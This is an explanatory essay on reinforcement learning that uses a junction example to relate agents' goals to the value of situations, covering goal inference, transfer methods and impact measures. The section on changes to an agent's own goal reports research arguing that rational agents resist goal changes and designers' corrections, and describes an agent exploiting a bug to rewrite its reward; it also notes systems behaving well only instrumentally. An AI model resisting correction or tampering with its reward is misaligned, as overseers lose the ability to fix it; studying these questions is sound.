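# How an agent's goals determine what situations are worth to it, and how those goals can be inferred from its behaviour

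## What are an agent's goal, its values and its behaviour?

An agent is anything that chooses actions in response to its situation. Animals, people, chess programs and delivery robots are all agents in this sense. We often explain an agent's behaviour by its goal. For example, we might say that a mouse ran to the right because it wanted the cheese. Goals also explain why an object can matter a great deal to one agent and not at all to another. A key, for instance, is worth a detour only to someone who wants what is behind the door it opens.

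Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long studied the link between goals and behaviour. The most exact vocabulary for it comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The terms apply to any agent, even one that did not learn its behaviour this way.

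### The junction

A small example can define every term. An agent stands at a junction of three paths. One leads to an apple three steps away, another to a key two steps away, and the third to a gem four steps away. A locked door blocks the path to the gem, and only the key opens it. The paths meet only at the junction, so an agent that wants the gem must walk two steps to the key, two steps back and four steps to the gem, eight in all. Picking up the key and opening the door take no extra time. A trial ends when the agent reaches the apple or the gem.

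The agent's situation, or state *s*, is everything at a given moment that affects what can happen next. Being at the junction with the key and being there without it are different states, because the agent can reach the gem in four steps only if it has the key. In each state the agent can take certain actions *a*, here a step along one of the paths. A transition rule, P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. At the junction every such probability is 0 or 1, because a step down the apple path, for example, always succeeds. If the floor were icy, a step might fail, and some probabilities would lie between 0 and 1.

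In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) use "environment" to mean the states, the actions, the transition rule and a discount factor, which is discussed below. This environment doesn't include a goal, so agents with quite different goals can share the same environment. Mathematicians call an environment together with a goal a Markov decision process.

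A policy, π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states the agent never reaches. It can name a single action, π(*s*), or give a probability to each, π(*a* | *s*). An observer usually sees only a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one trial. Somebody who watches the agent walk three steps to the apple learns what it did at the junction without the key, but not what it would do there with the key. Amin and Singh distinguish the problem in which the observer knows the full policy from the more realistic one in which the observer has only trajectories.

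### Reward, discounting and value

A goal is what the agent's choices aim at. Formally, it is a reward function R, which assigns a number to outcomes; for Amin and Singh, R(*s*) is the reward for arriving at state *s*. At the junction, the three candidate goals are the apple, the gem and the key. Each gives a reward of 1 on the first arrival at its target and 0 for everything else. Because only the first arrival counts, the state must also record whether the agent has already collected its reward. Otherwise, an agent with the key goal could earn more by repeatedly returning to where the key lay. "Reward" here means only a score for outcomes, so an agent can have a goal without anyone giving it anything.

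A reward now usually counts for more than the same reward later. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives after *n* steps counts for γⁿ of its full amount. At the junction, γ is 0.9, so for an agent that wants the apple and stands three steps away, the apple counts for 0.9³ = 0.729 of its full reward. Without discounting or some other penalty for taking longer, the agent would have no reason to prefer the straight path to a meandering one.

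The value of a situation is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that situation onward, given a goal and a policy. In symbols,

V(*s*; R, π) = E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward one step after *s*, r₂ the reward two steps after it, and so on. E stands for the expected value, an average over whatever chance there is in the environment or in the policy. (Many textbooks leave the first step undiscounted, which divides every value by γ and changes no comparison.)

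The value of a situation depends on the agent's policy as well as its goal. For an agent at the junction with the apple goal, the value is 0.729 if its policy is to walk straight to the apple. If it always fetches the key first, it needs seven steps and the value drops to 0.9⁷, about 0.478. If it tosses a coin to choose between the two routes, the value is their average, about 0.604. The highest value that any policy can attain from a state is V\*(*s*; R), and a policy that attains it from every state is optimal. When people say what a situation is worth to an agent without mentioning a policy, they usually mean this highest value.

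### Goal, value and belief

In everyday speech, "she values the key" may mean that she wants the key for its own sake, that she expects to do well once she has it, or just that she thinks it fits the door.

If an agent's goal is to get the apple, its reward is 0 everywhere except at the apple. But the value of its situation rises as it walks along the path, from 0.729 at the junction to 0.81 after one step and 0.9 after two, because the value of each place depends on how quickly the agent can get from there to the apple. If a tree fell across the path, all these values would change, but the goal would stay the same.

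An agent also has beliefs, which are its picture of the environment, including the transition rule, and they can be wrong. Suppose an agent wants the gem and wrongly believes that the door is unlocked. It walks down the gem path and expects a value of 0.9⁴, about 0.656. If it then pushes at the locked door for ever, the true value of its situation under that policy is 0. An observer who does not know about the mistake might conclude that the agent wants to be at the door.

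The same difficulty arises with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a person who believes that it will rain. She will be disposed to take an umbrella only if she also believes that it keeps off the water and does not want to get wet. Someone who likes getting wet may also believe that it will rain, yet leave the umbrella at home. Because behaviour depends on both belief and desire, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that an observer has to ascribe the two together. We expect a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another to go for the cheese, and that expectation depends on both what we suppose the mouse has seen and what we suppose it wants.

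In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate goal from belief in an AI system. They instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a large language model (a neural network trained on text), to walk to a goal square in grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Counting its wrong moves shows how often it erred but not why. So the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each cell contained a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. The predictions gave them a rough map of the grid as the model represented it.

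They then checked the moves that were wrong on the real grid against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of these moves would have been correct on that map. This is what one would expect from an agent that pursues its goal with a poor map, and a simple count of errors would not have shown this. But the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe identified only about 70% of cells correctly, and with four moves to choose from, a wrongly decoded map will sometimes favour the model's move by chance.

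### Why describe a system by a goal at all?

We can write down a reward function for anything, even a stone, so we need a reason to describe something as having a goal. Dennett's reason is that the description helps us predict behaviour. A person playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance). By 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for either method to be practical, even for their designers. The player could predict better by taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer would make the best move available, given the aim of winning and the information it had.

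*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how to predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and that having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

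Dennett recognises that the strategy could seem to apply to any object. The lectern in his lecture room behaves just like a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wishes above all to stay there. He excludes the lectern because this description gives us no prediction that we did not already have. The strategy works better for the agent at the junction. If the agent walks to the key, turns round, passes the apple path and heads for the locked door, "it wants the gem" explains the whole route and lets us predict what the agent will do if somebody moves the key.

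Dennett thinks goals are more than a convenience for the observer. We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martian physicists who can track every particle in a stockbroker's body and predict each movement of the broker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 shares. If they do not also see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern in the world.

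*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) bases a numerical measure on Dennett's idea. The measure reflects how well one can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it is optimizing a given goal. It is lowest for an agent that acts at random and highest for one that always takes a uniquely best action. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that any such measure can be objective. They argue that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system, and that it depends on the modeller's prior choices about what counts as an agent and what counts as a goal. Dennett could accept much of this. He grants that two rival descriptions of a person may predict about equally well, and says that whether they do is itself a matter of fact. But on his view there will sometimes be no fact about which of two goals an agent has, and so no one true goal to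 discover.

Realists require more than successful prediction. On the representational view of belief, believing something means having an inner representation with that content that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Applied to goals, this means that something inside the agent must represent the gem and help cause the agent to move towards it. Dennett expected some version of the inner-representation hypothesis to prove true of human brains, but he insisted that it was a separate empirical claim. In his view, the pattern in the behaviour is real even if nothing in the head matches it piece by piece.

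The disagreement matters in practice when a system behaves well only because doing so currently serves some other end. Arghal and colleagues give this possibility as one reason for looking inside AI systems. A follower of Dennett can reply that such a system has a different policy from a sincerely well-behaved one, because it would act differently in some situation that an observer with only a few trajectories hasn't yet seen. This seems right, but it doesn't cover two systems that would act identically in every situation. On Dennett's view, there is then no difference between their goals for the observer to miss, while the realist still sees one.

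Examining a model's internal activity does not settle the matter quickly either. Arghal and colleagues could decode a map from the model's activity, but altering that activity at single layers did not change its choice of moves. Only altering all layers at once had an effect, so it remains unclear how far the decoded map guides the moves. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but they leave open whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

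The mathematics requires only the weaker notion of a goal, on which a reward function is a candidate if an agent pursuing it would behave as this agent does. One problem is to work out from an agent's goal what each situation is worth to it and what it will do there. The reverse problem, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, is to work out which goals could have produced an agent's behaviour, given only that behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions generally fit the behaviour observed in a single environment.

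## How does a change of goal alter what the same situation is worth?

Being at the junction is worth 0.729 to an agent that wants the apple. If we change its goal to the gem and leave everything else the same, including the locked door, that value changes for two reasons.

The apple no longer earns anything, so if the agent still walked to it, the situation's value would fall to 0. We can call this rescoring, because the outcomes stay the same and only their scores change. But a capable agent would instead take the eight-step route to the gem by way of the key, and this change of policy raises the value from 0 to 0.9⁸, about 0.430.

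If R is the old goal, R′ the new one and π the best policy for R, the whole change is the sum of two parts:

V\*(*s*; R′) − V\*(*s*; R) = [V(*s*; R′, π) − V(*s*; R, π)] + [V\*(*s*; R′) − V(*s*; R′, π)]

The first bracket is the effect of rescoring, here −0.729, and the second is the effect of changing policy, here +0.430. Rescoring can raise or lower the value, but changing policy can never lower it, because an agent free to choose could have kept its old policy. If an agent acts from habit, as animals sometimes do after an experimenter has spoiled their food, it keeps its old policy and only rescoring changes the value.

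A change of goal can change the value of an agent's current plan without changing what it should do, or the other way round. If a gem-seeker's goal changes to the key, the plan's value rises from 0.430 to 0.81, but the agent doesn't need to act differently because it was already going to pick up the key after two steps. Suppose instead that an apple-seeker also gets a reward of 10 for the gem, while the apple still earns 1. Walking to the apple is still worth 0.729, but the route to the gem is now worth about 4.30, so the agent should turn towards the key.

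### Visits times rewards

The two effects are easier to see if we write the value of a policy in terms of the states it leads to. Let M^π(*s*, *s′*) be the expected number of visits to state *s′* by an agent that starts in *s* and follows π, where a visit after *t* steps counts as γᵗ of a visit:

M^π(*s*, *s′*) = Σₜ γᵗ P(*s*ₜ = *s′* | *s*₀ = *s*, π), for *t* = 1, 2, 3, …

The value of the policy is then the number of discounted visits to each state, times the reward there, added up over all states:

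V(*s*; R, π) = Σ M^π(*s*, *s′*) R(*s′*)

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines value this way, except that it also counts the starting state as a visit. For the gem-seeker, the discounted visits include 0.81 for picking up the key, 0.656 for passing the junction on the way back and 0.430 for reaching the gem.

The visits depend on the environment and the policy, and the rewards depend on the goal. So for a fixed policy, value is a linear function of the goal. If we double every reward, the value doubles, and if we add two reward functions, the policy's value under the sum is the sum of its values under each. Once we have counted a policy's visits, we can calculate its value under any goal without watching the agent again.

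The best attainable value is not linear, because the best policy may change with the goal. It is the largest of many linear functions, one for each policy:

V\*(*s*; R) = max over π of Σ M^π(*s*, *s′*) R(*s′*)

The best value under a mixture of two goals is never higher than the same mixture of the best values for each goal alone, because an agent with the mixed goal has to serve both goals with one policy, whereas two specialists could each use the policy that suits their own goal.

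### Three policies and three goals

The table gives the values of three policies at the junction under each of three goals. The key-seeker is an agent that walks to the key and stays there.

| Policy | Apple goal | Gem goal | Key goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-seeker's | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Gem-seeker's | 0 | 0.430 | 0.81 |
| Key-seeker's | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Each row shows rescoring, since the policy stays fixed while the goal changes, and each column shows the effect of changing the policy under one goal.

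The gem-seeker's policy is as good as any for the key goal, but the key-seeker's policy is worthless for the gem goal, because an agent that only wants the key is indifferent to whether it goes on to get the gem. An outcome can be within reach even where the table shows a 0. For example, the apple-seeker could get the gem, but its policy never takes it there.

### When a small change of goal changes behaviour

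Most agents want more than one thing. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to the gem and 1 − *w* to the apple. It can get only one, because the trial ends when it reaches either. Walking to the apple is worth 0.729(1 − *w*) and going for the gem is worth 0.430*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.63. Below that weight the agent should walk to the apple, and above it, fetch the key.

The agent's behaviour therefore changes abruptly, while the value of its situation changes continuously. With a weight of 0.62 on the gem, the agent goes to the apple and its situation is worth 0.277. With a weight of 0.64, it heads in another direction, towards an outcome more than twice as far away, and its situation is worth 0.275. On a graph of the best value against the weight, the line slopes down until 0.63 and then turns upwards, with a kink but no jump. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*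 (2014) explains that, for any weighted mixture of goals, the best value is likewise piecewise linear and convex in the weights.

Even a large change of goal may have no effect on behaviour if it does not cross the switching point. An agent with no interest in the gem and an agent that gives it a weight of 0.6 both walk straight to the apple, so an observer at the junction could not tell them apart.

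The switching point also depends on the situation and on how patient the agent is. An agent that already has the key is four steps from the gem and switches at a weight of about 0.53. If it doesn't have the key but its discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the longer walk reduces the gem's discounted value only slightly, and it switches at about 0.51.

Since many goals share a best policy, a few policies can be enough for all of them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex coverage set" for a set that contains a best policy for every weighting. At the junction, two policies cover every mixture of apple and gem. If the agent may also want the key, we need a third policy, which fetches the key and then walks to the apple. It scores 0.478 by the apple goal and 0.81 by the key goal.

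### Learning systems that can change goals

A reinforcement learning system that has learned the values for one goal ordinarily has to start again when the goal changes, even though much of what it learned was about the environment, which has not changed. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to reuse that knowledge.

They describe each step the agent takes by a list of features, φ, such as whether it has just reached the apple. A goal is a list of weights, **w**, which gives the reward for each feature. For each policy, the system learns the successor features ψ^π(*s*, *a*). These are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on. They generalise a scheme of Peter Dayan's from 1993, the successor representation, which counts visits to states.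 The value of the action under any goal is then

Q^π(*s*, *a*) = ψ^π(*s*, *a*) · **w**

For example, when an animal that was hungry becomes thirsty, the weights on food and water change, but the successor features of its old policy do not. Multiplying each successor feature by its new weight and adding the results gives the old policy's value under the new goal.

This handles the rescoring but not the change of policy. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, 2017) describes successor features as tied to the policy under which the system learned them. The apple-seeker's successor features contain a 0 for the gem, so no choice of weights can give an estimate of what a gem-seeker could achieve.

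To deal with this, Barreto and colleagues keep a library of policies and combine them by generalised policy improvement. In each state, the system estimates how well every policy would do under the new goal after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest score. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, apart from an allowance for errors in the estimates.

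The agent can also do better than every policy in its library. Suppose the library holds the three policies in the table, and the new goal gives a reward of 0.5 for the apple and 0.5 for the key. At the junction, the apple-seeker's policy is worth 0.365 under this goal and the other two are worth 0.405 each, so the agent heads for the key. Once it has the key, the gem-seeker's and key-seeker's policies would earn no further reward. The apple-seeker's policy would, because a policy covers every state, and from here it leads to the apple in five steps. So the agent turns round and fetches the apple. This route is worth 0.644, and none of the three policies would have taken it.

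Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by relying on its library. The loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance + ε)

where the distance is between the weights of the new goal and those of the nearest goal the agent has already solved, φ_max is the size of the largest feature vector, and ε allows for errors in the estimates. So an agent should do well on a goal that resembles one it knows. The guarantee can be very loose, though. Suppose an agent at the junction has solved the mixture with a weight of 0.62 on the gem and now faces a weight of 0.64. If it still walks to the apple, it loses about 0.013. The formula allows for a loss of more than 0.5, which is more than its whole situation is worth.

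In their first experiment, an agent had to cross four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. The objects came in three classes, and the researchers drew new rewards for each class every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. The method's average return was more than double that of another method that reuses old policies. That second method earned about twice as much as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that doesn't reuse old policies.

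The second experiment used a simulated robot arm with twelve target positions. The arm trained on only four of these, but it improved on the other eight as well. The researchers had supplied the distances to all twelve targets as features, which made the untrained goals easy to express and the improvement less surprising.

In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) had instead trained a neural network that takes both a state and a goal as input and estimates the best attainable value, V\*(*s*; *g*). The network has to learn both effects at once, because the best value already includes the change of policy. Their method starts with a table of values that has a row for each state and a column for each goal. It compresses each row and each column into a short list of numbers, then trains one network to produce the list for a state and another to produce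 the list for a goal. Combining the two lists gives an estimate of the value, even for a state and a goal that never appeared together in training.

How well this works depends on how unfamiliar the goal is. When Schaul and colleagues trained the system on a random half of the possible goals in a small maze, it did well enough on the other half to be useful. In a harder test, they trained it on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and then gave it goals in the fourth. It scored 24% on a scale where random behaviour scores 0% and the best possible behaviour scores 100%, so it had learned a little about how to reach places that had never been its goal.

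Researchers now combine the two ideas in behaviour foundation models. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as a system that learns about an environment without any rewards and, when later given a reward function, produces a good policy with no more planning or learning. The system learns a whole family of policies instead of a library of a few. Each policy has a list of numbers, *z*, that stands for a goal, and the system learns to predict which states each policy will visit. To pursue a new goal, it finds the *z* whose rewards fit that goal best and follows the matching policy.

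Many earlier systems could take a new goal only as a state to reach. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that they do not reliably handle goals that spread reward over many states, such as walking at a steady speed. Behaviour foundation models can handle both kinds of goal. *BeJEPA* (2026), for example, applies the approach to a simulated humanoid body. The goal is a target posture and position, written as a list of numbers. The system multiplies this list by the features it predicts for future states to get the value of its situation. The body moves into one position when given a single target and follows a movement when given a series of targets.

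These systems still can't take every goal. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), theory guarantees the best policy if the reward function is a weighted sum of the features the system has learned. At the junction, a system whose features covered the apple and the gem but not the key could not represent the key goal. The predictions are also hard to learn, according to *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), because the system has to improve its estimates using other estimates.

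### Values under different goals have no common scale

The numbers in the table depend on our decision to give each goal a reward of 1. If the gem's reward were 10, the gem-seeker would score 4.30 instead of 0.430 and would behave exactly as before. So we can't conclude that the apple-seeker, at 0.729, is better off than the gem-seeker. We can compare numbers only within a column, where they measure two policies by the same goal and so share a unit. Economists face a similar problem when they try to compare how much two people gain from something.

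This affects the rescoring part of a change in value, which subtracts a score under one goal from a score under another. When the apple-seeker becomes a gem-seeker, the −0.729 is meaningful only if one unit of apple reward is worth one unit of gem reward. The part due to the change of policy is unaffected, because both of its terms use the new goal.

The switching point also depends on the units. With a gem reward of 10, the agent would change direction at a weight of about 0.14 instead of 0.63. So to say how much an agent cares about the gem, we need to know both the weight and what one unit of each reward stands for.

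Researchers who want to average results over several goals have to choose a scale. Schaul and colleagues gave the best possible behaviour a score of 1 for every goal, and random behaviour a score of 0. In the robot-arm experiment, Barreto and colleagues gave a score of 1 to the average result of a standard algorithm trained on each task separately. These scales are sensible measures of performance, but they don't show that success at one goal matters as much as success at another.

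Turner and colleagues average over goals for a different reason, which is to define power. An agent's power in a state is roughly the best value it can attain from there, averaged over many possible goals. They acknowledge that the result depends on which goals are included and how likely each one is. If the only goal were to be in a particular state that the agent can never leave, the agent would, by this definition, have the most power in that state.

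### How an agent judges a change to its own goal

Suppose somebody offers to turn the apple-seeker into a gem-seeker before it sets off. The agent should judge the offer by its present goal, because it doesn't have the gem goal yet. By its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 0.729 and changing it is worth 0, because it would then walk past the apple path. The gem route is worth 0.430 only by the gem goal, so that value doesn't affect the choice. The agent should refuse, however large the reward for the gem under the new goal.

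A key-seeker has no reason to refuse to become a gem-seeker, since it would still pick up the key after two steps. But a gem-seeker should refuse to become a key-seeker that stops at the key.

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues on these grounds that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist becoming interested in checkers, because it would then play less chess.

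Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out the conditions under which the argument holds. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy or goal it will have at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent that evaluate the future differently. The table applies their definitions to the apple-seeker's choice.

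| Agent | How it expects to act after the change | Goal it judges by | Value of keeping the apple goal | Value of accepting the gem goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | As a gem-seeker | Apple | 0.729 | 0 |
| Ignorant | As an apple-seeker | Apple | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Hedonistic | As a gem-seeker | Gem | 0.729 | 0.430 |

Only the realistic agent has a dependable reason to refuse a new goal. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that a new goal will change what it does, so it is indifferent and may accept one by accident.

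The hedonistic agent judges each moment by whatever goal it will have at that moment. It turns down the gem goal in the table, but would accept it if the gem's reward were 10. An even better goal, by its reckoning, would give a reward of 1 at every step whatever happens, since standing at the junction for ever would then be worth 9. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent of this kind that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its goal with one that always gives full marks. The agent then has no reason to play well.

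A realistic agent can be proved to make only harmless changes to itself. The proof assumes that the agent starts with the best policy by its own goal and knows exactly how each change would affect its later behaviour. It also assumes that changing the agent doesn't directly affect what happens in the world or how the original goal scores it, so a new goal can matter only through what the agent goes on to do. The result covers only situations that the agent actually reaches and changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess player might still tamper with the program that reports its wins.

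The assumption that a change of goal has no direct effect on the world often fails when other people are involved. Suppose a passer-by will hand the apple-seeker an apple after one step if it agrees to want gems from then on. Judged by the apple goal, accepting is worth 0.9 and refusing is worth 0.729, so the agent should accept. Self-Aware Systems allows for cases like this, such as a very poor system that accepts payment for changing its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an AI system whose goals others can partly observe might change them to bargain better or to resist blackmail.

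When the argument does hold, a realistic agent that was given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, as Everitt and colleagues point out. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) proposes agents that would neither block nor seek a change of goal, at least for changes that their designers had planned for. At the junction, we could get this result by crediting the apple-seeker with 0.729 when it accepts the gem goal, so that it loses nothing by accepting. If the credit were larger than 0.729, the agent would have a reason to bring the change about.

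Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality, taking the necessary means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Southan gives the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never failed to pursue a goal she had, because nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal.

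A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that Marian's mistake is deciding not to press the button, rather than anything she does on the second day. When she makes that decision, she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one.

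The critic is right about agents whose goal is a reward function of the kind used here. The value of the apple-seeker's situation is a sum of future rewards, all scored by its current goal. If changing its goal means it will fail to reach an apple in three steps, that loss already counts against accepting the change. But Southan and colleagues are right that scoring future rewards by the current goal is a substantial assumption. Someone can want cake today without caring whether they will eat cake on a day when they no longer want it, and an agent like that has no reason to protect its goal.

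## What makes an object or event matter to an agent?

So far the junction has stayed the same while the agent's goal has changed. If we keep the goal fixed and take one thing away instead, we can measure how much that thing matters to the agent. The worth of an object *x* is the best value the agent can attain with the object present, minus the best value it can attain with the object absent:

worth(*x*; *s*, R) = V\*(*s* with *x*; R) − V\*(*s* without *x*; R)

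The key is worth 0 to the apple-seeker, whose situation has a value of 0.729 with or without it. The key is worth 0.430 to the gem-seeker, which can't reach the gem without it. This worth is instrumental, because the gem-seeker's goal gives no reward for the key itself. The key is worth 0.81 to the key-seeker, and this worth is terminal because its goal rewards the key itself. For an agent whose goal gives a reward of 1 for the key and 1 for the gem, the key has both kinds of worth. It is worth about 1.24 to that agent, and would still be worth 0.81 if somebody took the gem away.

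An object's worth to an agent also depends on what the agent could do without it. An agent that gives a weight of 0.64 to the gem and 0.36 to the apple will fetch the key, but the key is worth only about 0.013 to it, because without the key it would go to the apple and do almost as well. If the weight on the gem is 0.9, the key is worth about 0.315.

An object that only adds options can't have negative worth, since an agent that chooses well can ignore it. But some objects get in the agent's way. Without the locked door, the gem-seeker could reach the gem in four steps, for a value of 0.656, so the door is worth −0.226 to the gem-seeker.

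All these figures assume that the agent chooses the best policy. A gem-seeker that wrongly believes the door is unlocked will walk past a key worth 0.430 to it. This is one reason why estimates of worth based on behaviour can be wrong.

### Objects that replace or need each other

Suppose there are two identical keys, each two steps from the junction down its own path. If we remove either key alone, the gem-seeker uses the other and loses nothing. If we remove both, it loses 0.430. Somebody who tested the keys one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

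We can make the opposite mistake with the gem and a single key. Removing either one lowers the situation's value to the gem-seeker by 0.430. Adding these losses gives 0.861, but removing both objects lowers the value by only 0.430, because each is useless without the other. Economists call goods like the two keys substitutes, and goods like the key and the gem complements.

To find out what a group of objects is worth, we have to remove the whole group. Testing every group soon becomes impractical, because ten objects form more than a thousand groups. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the total among the objects by averaging each object's contribution over every order in which we could add them. Whichever of the two keys we add first contributes 0.430 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets a share of 0.215. The shares add up to the right total, but the agent would not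 lose 0.215 in any actual case.

### Objects that matter because they inform

Some objects are useful only for what an agent can learn from them. Suppose the gem is behind one of two open doors, each four steps from the junction in a different direction, and the agent considers both equally likely. Half the time it finds the gem after four steps. Otherwise it has to walk back and try the other door, which takes twelve steps in all. The gem is worth 0.656 at four steps and 0.282 at twelve, so the agent's situation is worth the average, 0.469. If a sign at the junction shows which door is right, the value rises to 0.656, so the sign is worth 0.187.

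"Best attainable value" here has to mean the best that the agent can do with the information available to it. There is always a policy of walking straight to the right door, with or without a sign, but an agent that doesn't know which door is right can only pick that policy by luck.

If reading the sign adds two steps to the journey, the agent still does better to read it (0.531) than to try a door without reading it (0.469). With four extra steps, reading it yields only 0.430, so the agent should just try a door. The sign is worth less to an agent that already has a good idea of where the gem is. It is worth only about 0.037 to an agent that rightly thinks there is a 90% chance that the gem is on the left, and nothing to an apple-seeker.

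An agent can also learn about its own goal. Suppose a courier has to bring back whatever the customer wants, which is equally likely to be the apple or the gem from behind the original locked door. If the courier has to guess, the apple is the better choice and the situation is worth 0.365. If the customer specifies the item before the courier leaves, the situation is worth 0.580 on average. According to a result in Alex Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), information of this kind never has negative value.

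### Attainable utility

In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) proposes that an event is a big deal to an agent when it changes how well the agent thinks it can get what it wants. This idea is known as attainable utility theory. The essay is part of the series *Reframing Impact* (2019), which Turner published under the name TurnTrout.

Turner gives the example of a traffic jam, which is a very big deal to commuters who are late for work but doesn't matter to anyone else. An exploding sun would matter to almost any agent on Earth, but not to an alien who sees it as a bright point in the sky. He also holds that impact is comparative. If we had all grown up expecting the sun to explode, the explosion would have no impact in this sense, but learning that it wouldn't happen would be a very big deal.

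Impact differs from worth because it depends on what the agent expected. The key at the junction is worth 0.430 to the gem-seeker whatever the agent expects. But if the agent was certain that the key would be there and finds it gone, its expectations drop by 0.430. If it thought there was an even chance, they drop by 0.215, and if it already knew that the key was gone, they don't drop at all.

On this theory, the size of the physical change an event causes doesn't determine how much the event matters. A huge rearrangement of stars that nobody could ever reach or be affected by would matter to no one here. Losing your keys can ruin your day, even though only a few grams of metal have moved. Earlier writers on side effects in AI mostly started from changes in the world, such as a robot breaking a vase, and then tried to define which changes were bad. Turner thinks this is backwards, because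 we care about the vase only for the sake of what we want.

An event can also change what an agent does without being a big deal in this sense. One reader of the essays gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger announces a destination. The address determines the whole journey, but if the driver has no preference between destinations, it doesn't change how well he can get what he wants. Turner agreed that the driver has only learned something. Similarly, an agent that knows there is a sign at the junction already expects 0.656, and reading that the gem is on the left rather than the right doesn't change that figure.

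Another reader complained that the theory seemed to be a tautology, since nothing could be a big deal to someone if it made no difference to their getting what they want. Turner agreed, but replied that although the idea looks obvious once stated, almost nobody who had written about impact had started from it, because they were tempted to ask how much the world has changed.

This is a fair defence of a definition, but Turner also wanted to explain why things feel like a big deal to people, and that explanation could be false. A third reader offered a possible counterexample, in which we learn that a distant planet has been destroyed. By our standards, its inhabitants' joy and suffering exactly cancelled out, and we could never have affected them. The news changes neither our expectations nor our plans, yet the reader thought it would still feel momentous. Turner replied that to him it would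 feel like learning a fact. The only evidence is introspection on both sides and Turner's report that his intuitions had made sense to about twenty people who had read the first essays. So the theory is safer as an account of what matters to an agent, given its goal, than as an account of human feelings.

### Things that matter whatever the goal

According to Turner, part of an event's impact is specific to agents with certain values, and part is shared by nearly all agents in the same position. A creature that cares only about pebbles would be upset to lose its pebbles, though most of us would not be. But an asteroid hitting the Earth would leave both the creature and us less able to achieve our goals.

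The measure of power that Turner and colleagues propose is meant to capture the common part. In the notation used here, it is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of V\*(*s*; R)

The first factor converts a discounted total into an average reward per step. In the simplest version, every state has its own reward, drawn at random between 0 and 1, which the agent earns each time it arrives there. An agent stuck in one state forever keeps getting that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either picks the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. If it can stay in the first state or alternate between the two, but can't stay in the second, its power is between these values, at about 0.588 when γ is 0.9.

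We can do the same for objects by averaging their worth over several goals. In the table, we assume the three goals at the original junction are equally likely and leave out the scaling factor.

| Object | Apple goal | Gem goal | Key goal | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.729 | 0 | 0 | 0.243 |
| Gem | 0 | 0.430 | 0 | 0.143 |
| Key | 0 | 0.430 | 0.81 | 0.413 |
| Locked door | 0 | −0.226 | 0 | −0.075 |

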